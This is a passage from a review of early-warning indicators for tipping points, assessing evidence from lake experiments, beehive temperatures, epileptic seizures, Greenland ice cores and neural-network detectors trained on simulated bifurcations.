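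All these tests used a few small lakes, and the researchers knew which one they were enriching and when. They also had daily data and a nearby reference lake, which few lake managers have. In 2023, *Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems* tested the same kind of alarm on three Ohio lakes, but the researchers first had to work out which lake could serve as the baseline.

### Whether a bloom is a tipping point

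A regime shift is a lasting change, but Peter Lake's large bloom crashed within the summer. An analysis of 34 years of data from 24,452 US lakes suggests that such temporary shifts are common. Among the lakes where climate affected the amount of algae, 71 per cent had abrupt but mostly temporary shifts, and only 13 per cent had the potential for regime shifts. However, algae can divide within days, so a bloom of several weeks lasts for many generations, and a state can maintain itself over that many generations without lasting for years.

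In *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data*, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues fitted curves to daily oxygen and pH data from five years of nutrient additions. They used the curves to estimate two stable states, one with little algae and one with a lot, and the unstable threshold between them. The method gave clear results when the lake changed a lot, but not when the changes were small or brief. A more direct test for two stable states would be to lower the nutrients slowly after a bloom and see whether the bloom persists at nutrient levels that had been too low to start it.

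The error rates are another reason for doubt. Critical slowing down should raise both variance and autocorrelation, but only the standard deviation gave useful alarms in these lakes. The autocorrelation test may be too weak. It compares the enriched lake's autocorrelation with a fixed alarm value of 0.95, so it can hardly distinguish the enriched lake from the reference lake if the reference lake's autocorrelation is already high. But the standard deviation could also rise simply because a lake with more algae can gain or lose more algae from one day to the next. In that case the alarm detects the early growth of the bloom. That could still be useful to lake managers, but it would not be a reason to trust critical slowing down in other systems.

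## Monitoring records from lakes, beehives and patients

In the lake experiments, researchers chose the lake, applied the stress and took measurements every day. But most records come from people who were counting fish, checking hives or treating patients for other reasons. If such a record continues past the event of interest, a researcher can compute the indicators using only the data from before it and check whether they would have given a correct warning.

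Monitoring records can test a warning signal only if the outcome is known. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signals in counts of two bird species. Nobody knows whether either population is about to crash, so the lack of a signal could be a correct all-clear or a missed warning.

### Turning points, breakpoints and critical transitions

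Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, analysed 126 records of 55 kinds of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each record and classed the curve at every moment as rising, falling or flat. They called a change from one class to another a "turning point", so a seabird colony that grew for 20 years and then levelled off would have one. They applied the same procedure to variance and autocorrelation, and counted a warning whenever either started or stopped rising. They considered a warning correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

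With variance, 9 per cent of the 170 cases were true positives, 53 per cent were false positives and 38 per cent were turning points without a warning. With autocorrelation, the shares of the 152 cases were 13, 47 and 40 per cent. These shares imply that variance gave a warning before 20 per cent of the turning points and that 15 per cent of its warnings were right. For autocorrelation, the figures were 24 and 21 per cent. Turning points occurred about 0.18 times per decade on average, so warnings issued at random would be right up to 18 per cent of the time. By this rough comparison, the indicators did about as well as chance.

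The scoring put the method at a disadvantage in some ways. One rise in an indicator could count as two false positives, one when it started and one when it stopped. The team also interpolated 85 of the records, which can add artificial autocorrelation. More importantly, a turning point is not necessarily a tipping point. Burthe and colleagues reply that recovery also slows before gentle transitions, as it does in the grazing model with K = 5. But a seabird colony may level off simply because the cliff is full, in which case no state has lost its stability and the theory predicts no signal.

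In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) therefore chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States where experts had already described a sudden, lasting shift and a feedback that could explain it. They defined a transition as a breakpoint, meaning a large and lasting step in the record, and required at least two of three statistical methods to place it within a year of each other. For one lake, a gap in the data meant they had to use a simpler comparison. This gave 16 records leading up to a breakpoint. They calculated four indicators for each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

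Autocorrelation rose in ten of the 16 records and the standard deviation in nine. Across all four indicators, the trend was in the expected direction in 56 per cent of the 64 cases, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. At least one indicator gave the expected signal in 14 of the 16 records, whereas four coin tosses per record would do so in 15. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with four for coin tosses. When the team compared the trends with those in surrogate data, only three of the 64 were significant for more than half of the window lengths tried.

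Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a transition, so they could not calculate how often the same trends appear when no transition follows. They repeated the analysis with the last years of each record removed, and some signals were present more than ten years before the breakpoint. In 17 cases the signal persisted at every cut, down to a minimum of three years of data. A signal present throughout the record may reflect a long period of instability, but it does not indicate when the lake will tip.

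*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) included lakes that did not tip and used a much stricter definition of a critical transition. It examined total phytoplankton (algae) and total zooplankton in each of nine lakes. To qualify, a plankton group had to shift abruptly both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients. Its values also had to fall into two clusters, and both states had to occur under the same conditions, which suggests hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton groups qualified. One of these was in Lake Monona, which has no recorded regime shift, and none were in Lake Mendota, which has a documented one.

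This gave 44 records of individual kinds of plankton that preceded a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best group of methods combined several records from a lake and predicted the outcome correctly 59 per cent of the time with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include 50 per cent. The standard sliding-window method, applied to one yearly record at a time, was right only 29 per cent of the time.

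The best all-round indicator measured slowing in the combination of plankton records with the strongest autocorrelation. With monthly data, it detected 62 per cent of the transitions and gave false alarms for 51 per cent of the stable cases. With yearly data, the figures were 70 and 48 per cent. An alarm was therefore only 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely before a transition as without one. If a lake has a 10 per cent chance of tipping, an alarm raises this to 12 to 14 per cent. Even these figures overstate the indicator's performance, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the methods of removing trends and seasons that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that tipped.

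### How the definition changes the score

The definition of a transition determines which alarms count as true. Suppose four of 100 lakes pass a fold bifurcation. An indicator rises before all four folds and also in half of the other 96 lakes, regardless of what happens to them, so it gives 52 alarms. The table scores these hypothetical alarms under three definitions, assuming that all four folds also meet the looser ones.

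| What counts as a transition | Number of transitions | Transitions detected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in trend | 40 | 55% | 42% |
| An abrupt, lasting step | 10 | 70% | 13% |
| A fold bifurcation | 4 | 100% | 8% |

Under the strictest definition, the detector has a perfect detection rate but very few of its alarms are right, so a researcher who reports only one of these figures will mislead readers about how well it works.

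Studies can also classify the same real record differently. Gsell and colleagues analysed zooplankton from Lake Washington as a likely critical transition, while O'Brien and colleagues classed the shift in that lake's zooplankton as abrupt but not a bifurcation. If an indicator does not rise before this shift, the result counts as a miss under the first classification and a correct negative under the second.

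The number of true positives also depends on the time limit. In Windermere, the variance of the pike record changed in 1979 and a turning point followed in 1990. Burthe and colleagues did not count this as a true positive because the 11-year gap exceeded their ten-year limit. In a separate test of 35 records, they found the warning and the turning point significantly related in only two, including this one. With that many records, one or two such results could easily be chance.

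### Ten beehives and three questions

Honeybees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer, but a weakening colony may do this less well. A cheap sensor can record the temperature without opening the hive. *Early warnings of bee colony failure* (Colin, Dakos and colleagues, 2024) reported that, in three separate datasets, temperature regulation distinguished failing colonies from healthy ones weeks before the failing colonies died. The work later appeared in a journal as *Temperature as an early warning signal of honeybee colony failure* (2025).

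In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on other hives. They asked separately whether the system can produce the signal, whether the available data can show it, and whether it predicts what happens.

A published network of influences on a single bee's health contains feedbacks that could create two stable states, so a fold is possible. But any reliable measurement of a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can track one bee's health over time.

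For a whole colony, the team used a model with H bees working in the hive and F foragers. With N = H + F, it is

dH/dt = LN/(w + N) − R

dF/dt = R − mF

The queen can lay up to L eggs a day, and w sets how large a colony must be to raise most of them. Hive bees become foragers at a rate R = H(α − σF/N), which falls when there are already many foragers. Foragers die at a rate m. As m rises, the colony shrinks smoothly until it reaches zero at a transcritical bifurcation, and two more detailed models behave the same way. Slowing down should therefore occur, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the model also predicts an obvious drop in average colony size. With the team's parameter values, the equations give about 7,400 bees at m = 0.25 and about 260 at m = 0.35, just before the threshold at 0.355. Anyone who could count the bees would notice the decline without measuring fluctuations.

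To find out how much data the signal requires, Proverbio and colleagues simulated the colony at ten death rates between those two values. They calculated variance and autocorrelation at each rate and tested for a trend across the ten. A year of data at each rate gave no lasting significant signal, even with ten measurements a day. When they measured at least every 100 days, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days at each rate, or 44 years in all. The model has no seasons, which would complicate the record.

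The colony's slow recovery helps explain this. Solving the equations shows that a small disturbance takes about 75 days to shrink to 37 per cent of its size at m = 0.25, and more than three years at m = 0.35. A year of frequent measurements therefore contains few independent fluctuations. (The recovery rates printed in the paper correspond to only 13 and 18 days, but the rate should be close to zero so near the threshold.)

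The team then tested the indicators on temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy, covering August to November 2018. The hives were in two groups of five, four kilometres apart. One group was left infested with the mite *Varroa destructor*, a common cause of colony loss, and the other was treated. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated colonies survived. The table gives the AUC for each indicator, where 0.5 is chance.

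| Indicator | Daily averages | Measurements every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they were poor predictors because healthy hives showed similar trends. The daily minimum temperature, which Colin and colleagues had found promising, did no better. The mean temperature scored highest, but all hives cool as winter approaches. When the team set an alarm at the threshold that best separated the daily records, it went off in all six surviving colonies but in only two of the four that collapsed.

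The sample of four collapsed colonies and six survivors makes only 24 pairs. If each colony contributes one score, an indicator with no predictive value would have an AUC between about 0.3 and 0.7 about two-thirds of the time. Every AUC in the table is in that range, so the data cannot show that the mean is better than variance, or that either differs from chance. They are stronger evidence against a nearly perfect alarm, which would be unlikely to have an AUC of 0.48.

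The experiment also cannot fully separate the effects of collapse from those of infestation, since the mites may affect temperature in ways unrelated to an approaching threshold. Temperature did not follow colony size closely either. In some hives it stayed stable while the number of bees fell, and in others it fell while the number held steady or grew. Proverbio and colleagues therefore recommend measuring colony size directly. They add that an unreliable warning a month ahead could still help a beekeeper who can act on it.

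### Brain recordings before epileptic seizures

Patients with epilepsy can have many seizures, so a researcher can test the same indicator repeatedly on the same brain. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) analysed recordings from 28 patients who had electrodes in their brains while doctors prepared for surgery. The recordings covered 2,056 hours, 105 seizures and about 1,650 brain sites.

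The team calculated variance and autocorrelation about every 20 seconds. They compared the values in the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. To check whether the results could be due to chance, they shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures to produce 19 sets of false seizure times. A site passed if the indicator distinguished the periods before real seizures better than it distinguished those before false seizures in any of the 19 sets, which would happen by chance about one time in 20.

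235 sites passed for autocorrelation and 190 for variance, compared with about 82 expected by chance. But at most of these sites the indicators pointed to faster rather than slower recovery before a seizure. After Wilkat and colleagues checked where the remaining sites were, two or three patients still showed slowing, at 1 to 2 per cent of their sites. Shorter pre-seizure periods gave similar results. The indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, which could hide a signal or imitate one.

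In *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from 2,871 seizures in 14 patients with an implanted device. Variance and autocorrelation rose and fell in daily cycles and, in some patients, also in cycles of several days or weeks. Seizures tended to occur while these indicators were rising, although in four patients most occurred while the indicators were falling.

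Recording length may explain part of the disagreement. Maturana and colleagues had about 17 months of recordings per patient, while Wilkat and colleagues had about three days, too short to reveal a cycle lasting weeks. The two teams also measured different things, and an indicator that is rising through a ten-day cycle may still be below its average in the four hours before a seizure.

Seizures may match a cycle because sleep or medication affects both, so the match does not show that slowing near a bifurcation causes the seizures. Kashyap, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Critical dynamics and interictal epileptiform discharge* that researchers already use daily and multi-day cycles in brain activity to forecast seizures. The indicators could therefore help forecast seizures even if the theory behind them is wrong for epilepsy.

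### Poor data, or the wrong kind of transition

Defenders of the method can explain these results in two ways. One is that the data were too poor. Gsell told the Dutch magazine Resource (2017) that sampling weekly or every two weeks was part of the problem, and expected prediction to become possible in future.

The evidence is mixed so far on whether more frequent sampling improves the scores, as it should if infrequent sampling is the main problem. Gsell and colleagues found no difference between fortnightly and monthly records. In the beehives, replacing daily averages with measurements every 20 minutes improved the score for variance but worsened it for autocorrelation. O'Brien and colleagues got better results from sliding windows with monthly data than with yearly data, but their best group of methods did better with yearly data. None of these comparisons tested longer records, which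 may matter more than frequent sampling for systems that recover slowly, though a method that needs 44 years of data from a beehive would be impractical for beekeepers even if the theory is right.

The other explanation is that the transitions were of a kind the theory doesn't cover. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that seizures may be noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, which may give no recognisable warning. This is a reasonable objection to the test by Burthe and colleagues, which included many such changes among its turning points. The objection is weaker for lakes with a documented shift and a known feedback. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider shallow lakes the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect slowing down. O'Brien and colleagues also identified their critical transitions without using the indicators, and the indicators still did poorly.

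The method becomes untestable if people see the result before deciding whether either explanation applies. Suppose a lake tips without a warning, and a defender of the method concludes from the missing warning alone that the lake cannot have passed a fold. This reasoning would remove every miss from the test, so no lake could count against the method. The same happens if data count as good enough only when they contain a signal. Researchers therefore have to decide which transitions qualify, and how much data they need, before they calculate the indicators. The first two questions about the beehives can serve this purpose if researchers answer them before the third.

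Even then, a manager, unlike a researcher looking back, needs to know before the lake tips whether the warning works for that kind of lake. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hysteresis, the main feature that separates a critical transition from a steep but continuous change, becomes visible only when conditions ease again. The manager therefore needs a model of the lake or experience with similar ones.

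Scheffer, who had helped to popularise the signals, said in Resource that chance makes it impossible to predict a shift, and that "we no longer speak of early warning signals but of indicators of resilience". This claim is more modest but harder to refute with monitoring records, because a lake that shows rising variance and never tips may have lost resilience but avoided a shift by chance. Researchers can test the claim only by measuring resilience another way, such as by disturbing the system and timing its recovery, as Veraart and colleagues did with cyanobacteria. Monitoring records rarely include such measurements.

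## Abrupt climate changes in ice cores and sediments

A 40-year monitoring record rarely contains more than one or two regime shifts. Ice sheets and seafloor sediments preserve evidence of abrupt climate changes over tens of thousands of years or more. Researchers can use this indirect evidence to examine whether early-warning signals preceded changes as large as those people now fear.

### What ice and mud record

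Snow that falls on Greenland is buried by later snow and turns to ice. Researchers drill out a core, cut it into short pieces and measure the proportion of heavy oxygen atoms in each. This proportion is generally lower when the climate is colder, so it serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for temperature. It also depends on where the moisture came from and when in the year the snow fell. Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, cite a model in which it depends mainly on winter sea ice in the North Atlantic, rather than on temperature at the drilling site. Sediment cores provide other proxies, such as the shade of the mud or the amount of desert dust in it.

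Researchers date the Greenland ice back to about 60,000 years ago by counting annual layers. Errors in the count accumulate with depth, but Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, considers them irrelevant to early-warning analysis. The indicators depend more on the time between neighbouring samples than on the samples' exact age.

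Ice layers get thinner with depth, so a piece of a given length covers more years in older ice. In the NGRIP core from North Greenland, a 5-centimetre piece covers 2.4 years on average, but some cover more than five. If a disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in five years, samples five years apart have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.37, and samples 2.5 years apart have one of 0.61. Autocorrelation can therefore rise towards the present even if recovery has not slowed.

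Interpolating to even steps has the opposite effect, because it adds the most autocorrelation to the older, sparser part of the record. For example, linearly interpolating uncorrelated measurements from ten-year to five-year steps raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to 0.67 and cuts the variance by a quarter.

Burrowing animals mix sediment, and water molecules diffuse through snow and ice, which smooths the records. Averaging each layer with the one below gives unrelated values an autocorrelation of 0.5 and halves their variance. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that diffusion in ice should not create a trend before a climate shift, because it does not depend on the shift. But if mixing gets stronger over time, autocorrelation will rise and variance will fall. Rietkerk and colleagues list burrowing in sediments among the possible causes of misleading signals.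 Smoothing can also hide a real signal by erasing the fast fluctuations that contain it.

### Eight ancient shifts

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues looked for slowing down before eight shifts that other researchers had explained by a feedback. The shifts were the cooling that gave the Earth ice caps 34 million years ago, the ends of the last four glaciations, two later shifts near the end of the last ice age (the Bølling-Allerød transition and the end of the Younger Dryas cold period), and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. Four of the records came from one Antarctic ice core, one from a Greenland ice core and three from sediments.

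The team cut each record off before the shift, interpolated it to evenly spaced points and followed the standard procedure, with a window half the record's length. Autocorrelation rose in all eight records, with Kendall's tau between 0.17 and 0.83 and an ordinary p-value below 0.05 in every case. That p-value does not account for the overlap between windows, so the team also compared each record with 1,000 surrogates from each of three methods: shuffling, Fourier phase randomisation and an AR(1) model.

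Of the eight rises in autocorrelation, only those before the first ice caps, the end of the last glaciation and the end of the Younger Dryas were unlikely to be chance. These three records had 482, 591 and 2,652 points, while the other five had between 40 and 259. Dakos and colleagues accept that four of those five rises may well be chance. The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, almost a century apart, and its autocorrelation was negative. In the simple theory, autocorrelation equals exp(−kΔt), where k is the recovery rate and Δt is the time between points. This is always positive, so the North African rise cannot measure slower recovery.

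The team also used Fisher's method to combine the eight p-values into one, and got 0.003. This is strong evidence that the eight rises were not all due to chance, but it does not show that all eight systems slowed down. Three p-values of 0.01 and five of 0.5, the average when there is no effect, would combine to about 0.005. The abstract's claim that slowing down preceded all eight shifts is therefore too strong. Fisher's method also assumes that the tests are independent, but a flaw in the Antarctic core could affect four of the records.

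### Why variance should rise too

Ditlevsen and Johnsen objected that rising autocorrelation alone is not enough to show that a tipping point is approaching. In the theory from the first section, the variance is s²/(2k) and a disturbance typically lasts for a time 1/k, where k is the recovery rate. The variance divided by this time is s²/2, which does not depend on k. If recovery slows while the noise stays the same, the variance and the duration of disturbances must therefore grow in proportion. Autocorrelation could rise alone only if the noise weakened just enough to cancel the rise in variance.

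This is a good argument for a system that follows the simple equation, but a real archive may not preserve the relation, because stronger mixing can reduce variance while raising autocorrelation.

They tested for both signals before the Dansgaard-Oeschger events of the last ice age, when Greenland warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades and then cooled over centuries or millennia. Neither signal rose significantly before any of the 17 events they examined in the NGRIP core. They concluded that random fluctuations triggered the events, which would make them almost unpredictable. The waiting times between events support this conclusion, because they fit the pattern expected if the chance of an event is the same every year.

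But the missing signals are weaker evidence than the paper suggests when it says they "exclude the bifurcation scenario". In its simulation of an approaching bifurcation, autocorrelation estimates were much less certain than variance estimates, so a real rise in autocorrelation could be hard to detect. Boers also describes the data as interpolated to 50-year steps, although Ditlevsen and Johnsen give a resolution of one year in one place and five in another. With 50-year steps, a process that recovers within a decade or two would show almost no autocorrelation.

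### Signals in fast fluctuations

Rypdal suggested in 2016 that a fast part of the climate system, such as sea ice, might pass a bifurcation while slower climate changes hid the signal. Boers tested this on 17 transitions in the NGRIP record, comprising 16 Dansgaard-Oeschger events and the end of the Younger Dryas. He interpolated the record to five-year steps and removed fluctuations slower than 100 years. He then calculated variance and autocorrelation in 200-year windows from the cold period before each transition, stopping 200 years before the warming. Variance rose significantly before 12 of the transitions, autocorrelation before seven, and both before six.

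When 17 transitions are tested, some signals could appear by chance. Boers therefore chose 17 random moments in the record, counted the signals before them, and repeated this 10,000 times. On this test, significance at the 5 per cent level required nine signals for variance, seven for autocorrelation and five for both together. The result for variance is well above its threshold, but the result for autocorrelation only just reaches its threshold.

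The threshold for variance also suggests that false alarms were common. If random moments gave a signal 5 per cent of the time, we would expect about one signal in 17 moments, and four would be surprising. A threshold of nine implies a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent. Some of the random stretches may have included a change from a warm to a cold period, which could change the variance. Even so, variance gave a signal before 71 per cent of the real events, so a signal was only about 2.4 times as likely before an event as before a random moment. Boers acknowledges that the signals have "little predictive power".

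Boers also estimated variance and correlation time in 55 overlapping frequency bands to find the range of fluctuation periods with the most signals. With 17 events per band, that makes 935 tests for each indicator, of which about 47 would be significant by chance if the false-positive rate were truly 5 per cent. The band from 10 to 50 years had 12 signals for variance, eight for correlation time and seven for both, and all three counts were above their chance thresholds. But those thresholds do not account for choosing the band from among 55. Several neighbouring bands gave similar results, which could be due to either a real signal or the overlap between bands.

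The dust record from the same core showed a variance signal before only two events, although it is strongly correlated with the oxygen record. Boers concludes that the atmosphere is less likely to have triggered the warmings. The oxygen signals could also come from how ice records oxygen rather than from the climate.

### From twelve signals to five

Hummel and colleagues, including Boers, repeated the analysis and found that one of the 12 variance signals had come from a different indicator because of a calculation error. Changing the significance test made a much larger difference. Boers had made surrogates by randomising the series of indicator values. The new test randomised the oxygen data and recalculated the indicator for each surrogate, using the same windows as for the real record.

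The table shows how many of the 17 transitions have a significant signal in the NGRIP core. The new test's thresholds come from treating the transitions as independent, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false signal.

| Analysis | Variance | Autocorrelation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boers, as published | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Same method, error corrected | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| New significance test | 4 | 2 | 1 |
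| All changes to the method | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Original, unevenly spaced data | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Needed for significance in the new test | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Variance still gives more signals than chance would explain, but autocorrelation does not. The joint signals also pass this test, but a single one is enough to pass, since chance alone would produce at least one only about 4 per cent of the time. Hummel and colleagues looked for joint signals with two pairs of indicators in each of six records, and 12 independent searches of this kind would find at least one by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

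Comparing cores is another check, because a climate signal should appear in more than one place. None of the 17 transitions had a significant signal in the same indicator in all six records, which came from four drilling sites. The GRIP and GISP2 cores are only 28 kilometres apart, yet autocorrelation gave four signals in GISP2 and none in GRIP. Transitions 1, 6 and 12, numbered from the youngest, had the most consistent signals, mainly in variability and in the more finely sampled cores.

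Poor data may explain some of the disagreement. The GRIP and GISP2 records have one value every 20 years, so a 200-year window contains only ten. A rise in autocorrelation from 0.3 to 0.7 between two such windows is about one standard error, by the formula in the section on computing a warning. With one value every five years, a window has 40 values and the same rise is about two standard errors. The cold periods last 1,588 years on average, but the shortest lasts 35, which is too short for one window.

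Whether early-warning signals appear before the end of the Younger Dryas can depend on the archive. This shift was one of the three convincing cases in 2008, when Dakos and colleagues used sediment from the Cariaco Basin off Venezuela. But Hummel and colleagues found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before the same shift in the NGRIP ice core.

### Bayesian estimates from the same core

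Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, fitted an AR(1) model whose autocorrelation changes linearly from the start of a cold period to its end. They adjusted the model for the time between samples, and used neither windows nor interpolation. They counted a signal when the probability that autocorrelation was rising was at least 95 per cent. Three ways of handling the trend in the data gave signals before five of the 17 events, and a more flexible curve gave signals before six.

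If each event had a 5 per cent chance of a false signal, five or more of the 17 would show one only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But the average probability across all 17 was too low to count as a signal for the group. The events with signals also differ between the two studies. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues highlight signals before events 2, 5, 9 and 11, whereas Hummel and colleagues, using the unevenly spaced data from the same core, found rising autocorrelation before events 6, 10 and 12.

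An AR(1) model also assumes that the influence of a disturbance fades exponentially. Many climate records have long memory, meaning that the influence fades so slowly that values far apart in time remain linked. Slow swings are normal in such a record, and fitting an AR(1) model can make them look like a change in recovery. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) therefore uses a long-memory model that also allows the variance to change, and finds no convincing signals of rising autocorrelation before the Dansgaard-Oeschger events. Myrvoll-Nilsen worked on both studies, so the different conclusions reflect a change of model more than a disagreement between teams.

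Tests that use the long-memory model can also miss real changes. Sørbye and colleagues measure memory with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for no memory and approaches 1 for very strong memory. When they simulated a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 in records of 200 points, their estimate increased in 73 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 1,000 points, it increased in 92 per cent. At NGRIP's average spacing, a cold period of average length contains about 650 samples.

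### Quiet stretches as controls

All these studies look back from a known shift, so they cannot show how often the same signals appear when no shift follows. Selecting records by their outcome also risks the prosecutor's fallacy, although ending the analysis 200 years before each warming, as Boers did, should reduce that bias. A later review by Dakos and colleagues found that most published case studies of early warnings reported positive results. These results are a poor guide to how reliable the signals are if researchers mainly examine systems known to have tipped.

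The random moments Boers used are closer to a real control than surrogates are, because they come from the same ice and include its sampling problems. A better test would use a fixed time horizon, as Du Plessis and colleagues advise. Researchers could divide the 48,000 years of the NGRIP record into 96 periods of 500 years and, at the start of each, use only older data to forecast whether a warming will occur within it. At least 79 of the periods contain no warming, so researchers could count false alarms as well as missed events.

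Even that test would not show whether critical slowing down works as predicted, because nobody knows what caused the Dansgaard-Oeschger events. The lack of a signal is what the theory predicts if the events were noise-induced, but a failure of the method if they were bifurcations. Ditlevsen and Johnsen inferred the cause from a lack of signals, and Boers inferred it from their presence. Both inferences assume that the signals are reliable, so the events cannot also be evidence of that reliability.

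*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2025) measures the climate's response to volcanic eruptions, which act much like experimental disturbances. Ordinary fluctuations may not push the climate in the direction in which it recovers slowly, and using eruptions avoids this problem. Controls are still needed, because the response to an eruption could also change when no warming is approaching.

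The warmings may not be the best guide to the future either, because many researchers link them to a strengthening of the Atlantic's overturning currents, while the concern now is that the currents will weaken or stop. Hummel and colleagues suggest that the return from warm to cold conditions is a closer comparison. They report that Mitsui and Boers (2024) found robust signals before those coolings in oxygen and dust records from three Greenland cores. This agreement across cores and proxies is stronger than anything found for the warmings. However, the coolings were more gradual, and slowing down can also precede a gradual change with no tipping point.

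## Machine-learning detectors trained on simulated transitions

Researchers can study about 17 abrupt warmings in the Greenland ice cores, and many of the systems that worry people most have no recorded transition. A neural network usually needs thousands of labelled examples to learn to tell one kind of record from another, so researchers simulate them. They generate a large library of artificial series, some of which end at a tipping point, train a network to pick those out, and then apply it to a real record.

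Like the classical signals, the approach relies on very different systems following nearly the same equation close to a bifurcation. A varied enough library should therefore contain something that resembles the real system. The network may also be able to use parts of that equation that the classical signals leave out. Near a fold, a push y changes at the rate −2√m·y − y², and the classical signals leave out the y² term. At m = 0.25, a push of 0.2 starts to shrink at a rate of 0.24 if it is away from the ridge, but only 0.16 if it is towards it. Fluctuations near a fold are therefore lopsided, while the simplest equation for a Hopf bifurcation is the same in all directions.

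### Building the library

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, made their library from random equations. Each model has two variables, and the rate of change of x is

dx/dt = a₁ + a₂x + a₃y + a₄x² + a₅xy + a₆y² + a₇x³ + a₈x²y + a₉xy² + a₁₀y³

with a second equation of the same form for y. The team drew the 20 coefficients at random, set half of them to zero, and gave the cubic terms negative signs to discourage solutions that run off to infinity.

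They kept the models that settled into a steady state and varied each remaining coefficient between −5 and 5, looking for fold, transcritical and Hopf bifurcations. For each bifurcation they ran two noisy simulations, one in which the coefficient moved steadily to the bifurcation and one in which every coefficient stayed fixed. The runs with fixed coefficients formed a fourth, "neutral" class. Noise often tipped a system early, so they cut each series off before the jump. They produced 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 series of 1,500 points.

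Next they subtracted a smooth curve from each series and divided what was left by its average size. The division removes information about the series' overall variance, so the network can use only changes in variance within a series.

The network's two main parts are a convolutional layer, which scans short stretches of the series for recurring patterns, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which processes those patterns in order and retains information about earlier ones. The output is four probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. Bury and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 such networks. On simulations held back from training, the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are right, was 84 per cent for the short series and 88 per cent for the long ones.

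### Tests outside the library

The team then tried the networks on three published models and three sets of real data, none of which they had used in training. They compared the networks' area under the ROC curve (AUC) with that of rising variance and rising autocorrelation, using forecasts made in the last fifth of each run-up.

| Test | Stable series for comparison | Network's AUC |
|---|---|---|
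| Harvested population (fold) | Same model, fixed conditions | Much higher than both |
| Predator and prey (Hopf) | Same model, fixed conditions | Much higher than both |
| Predator and prey (transcritical) | Same model, fixed conditions | Much higher than both |
| Disease model, opinion on vaccines | Same model, fixed conditions | Much higher than both |
| Disease model, number infectious | Same model, fixed conditions | All three close to chance |
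| Loss of oxygen in Mediterranean sediments | Artificial AR(1) series | Much higher than both |
| Heated tube that starts to hum (Hopf) | Same tube, constant voltage | Much higher than both |
| Ancient climate shifts | Artificial AR(1) series | Like autocorrelation, above variance |

The network also usually identified the right type of bifurcation, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do. The exception was the heated tube, where it predicted the correct type, Hopf, only slightly more often than fold. When given less of each record, it still did better than the classical indicators in every test except the one using the number of infectious people, though Bury and colleagues call for further statistical tests of this advantage.

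The comparison favoured the network in some ways. The scoring counted only a rise in autocorrelation as a warning, but autocorrelation fell before the predator–prey Hopf bifurcation because the populations tended to oscillate. A researcher who expected oscillations would have looked for the fall. Bury and colleagues also chose real datasets in which earlier studies had reported slowing down, so these tests provide little evidence about systems like the lakes and beehives where the classical signals did poorly.

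The heated tube is the only real system in the table with real stable data, which consists of 20 series, two from each of ten recordings. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 20 independent series, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

The climate records cover seven of the eight shifts that Dakos and colleagues studied in 2008. For each record, the team generated ten stable series from an AR(1) model fitted to the first fifth of the data. Four of the seven records have at most 259 points, so their fits used about 50 points or fewer. The artificial series also lack the uneven sampling and mixing of a real archive. A network could therefore separate real records from artificial ones without detecting an approaching transition. Stable stretches of the same cores would have been a fairer comparison.

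### How smoothing changed the verdict

In 2022 Dablander and Bury showed that the network's classification could depend on how a researcher prepares the data. If a series has no trend, a researcher might reasonably not detrend it, but the network could then misclassify it. In *Reply to Dablander and Bury*, Bauch and Anand accept the point on behalf of the original team. The network had learned features of the smoothing filter as well as of bifurcations. Bauch and Anand compare this with image classifiers that mistake a cat for a dog after someone changes a single pixel.

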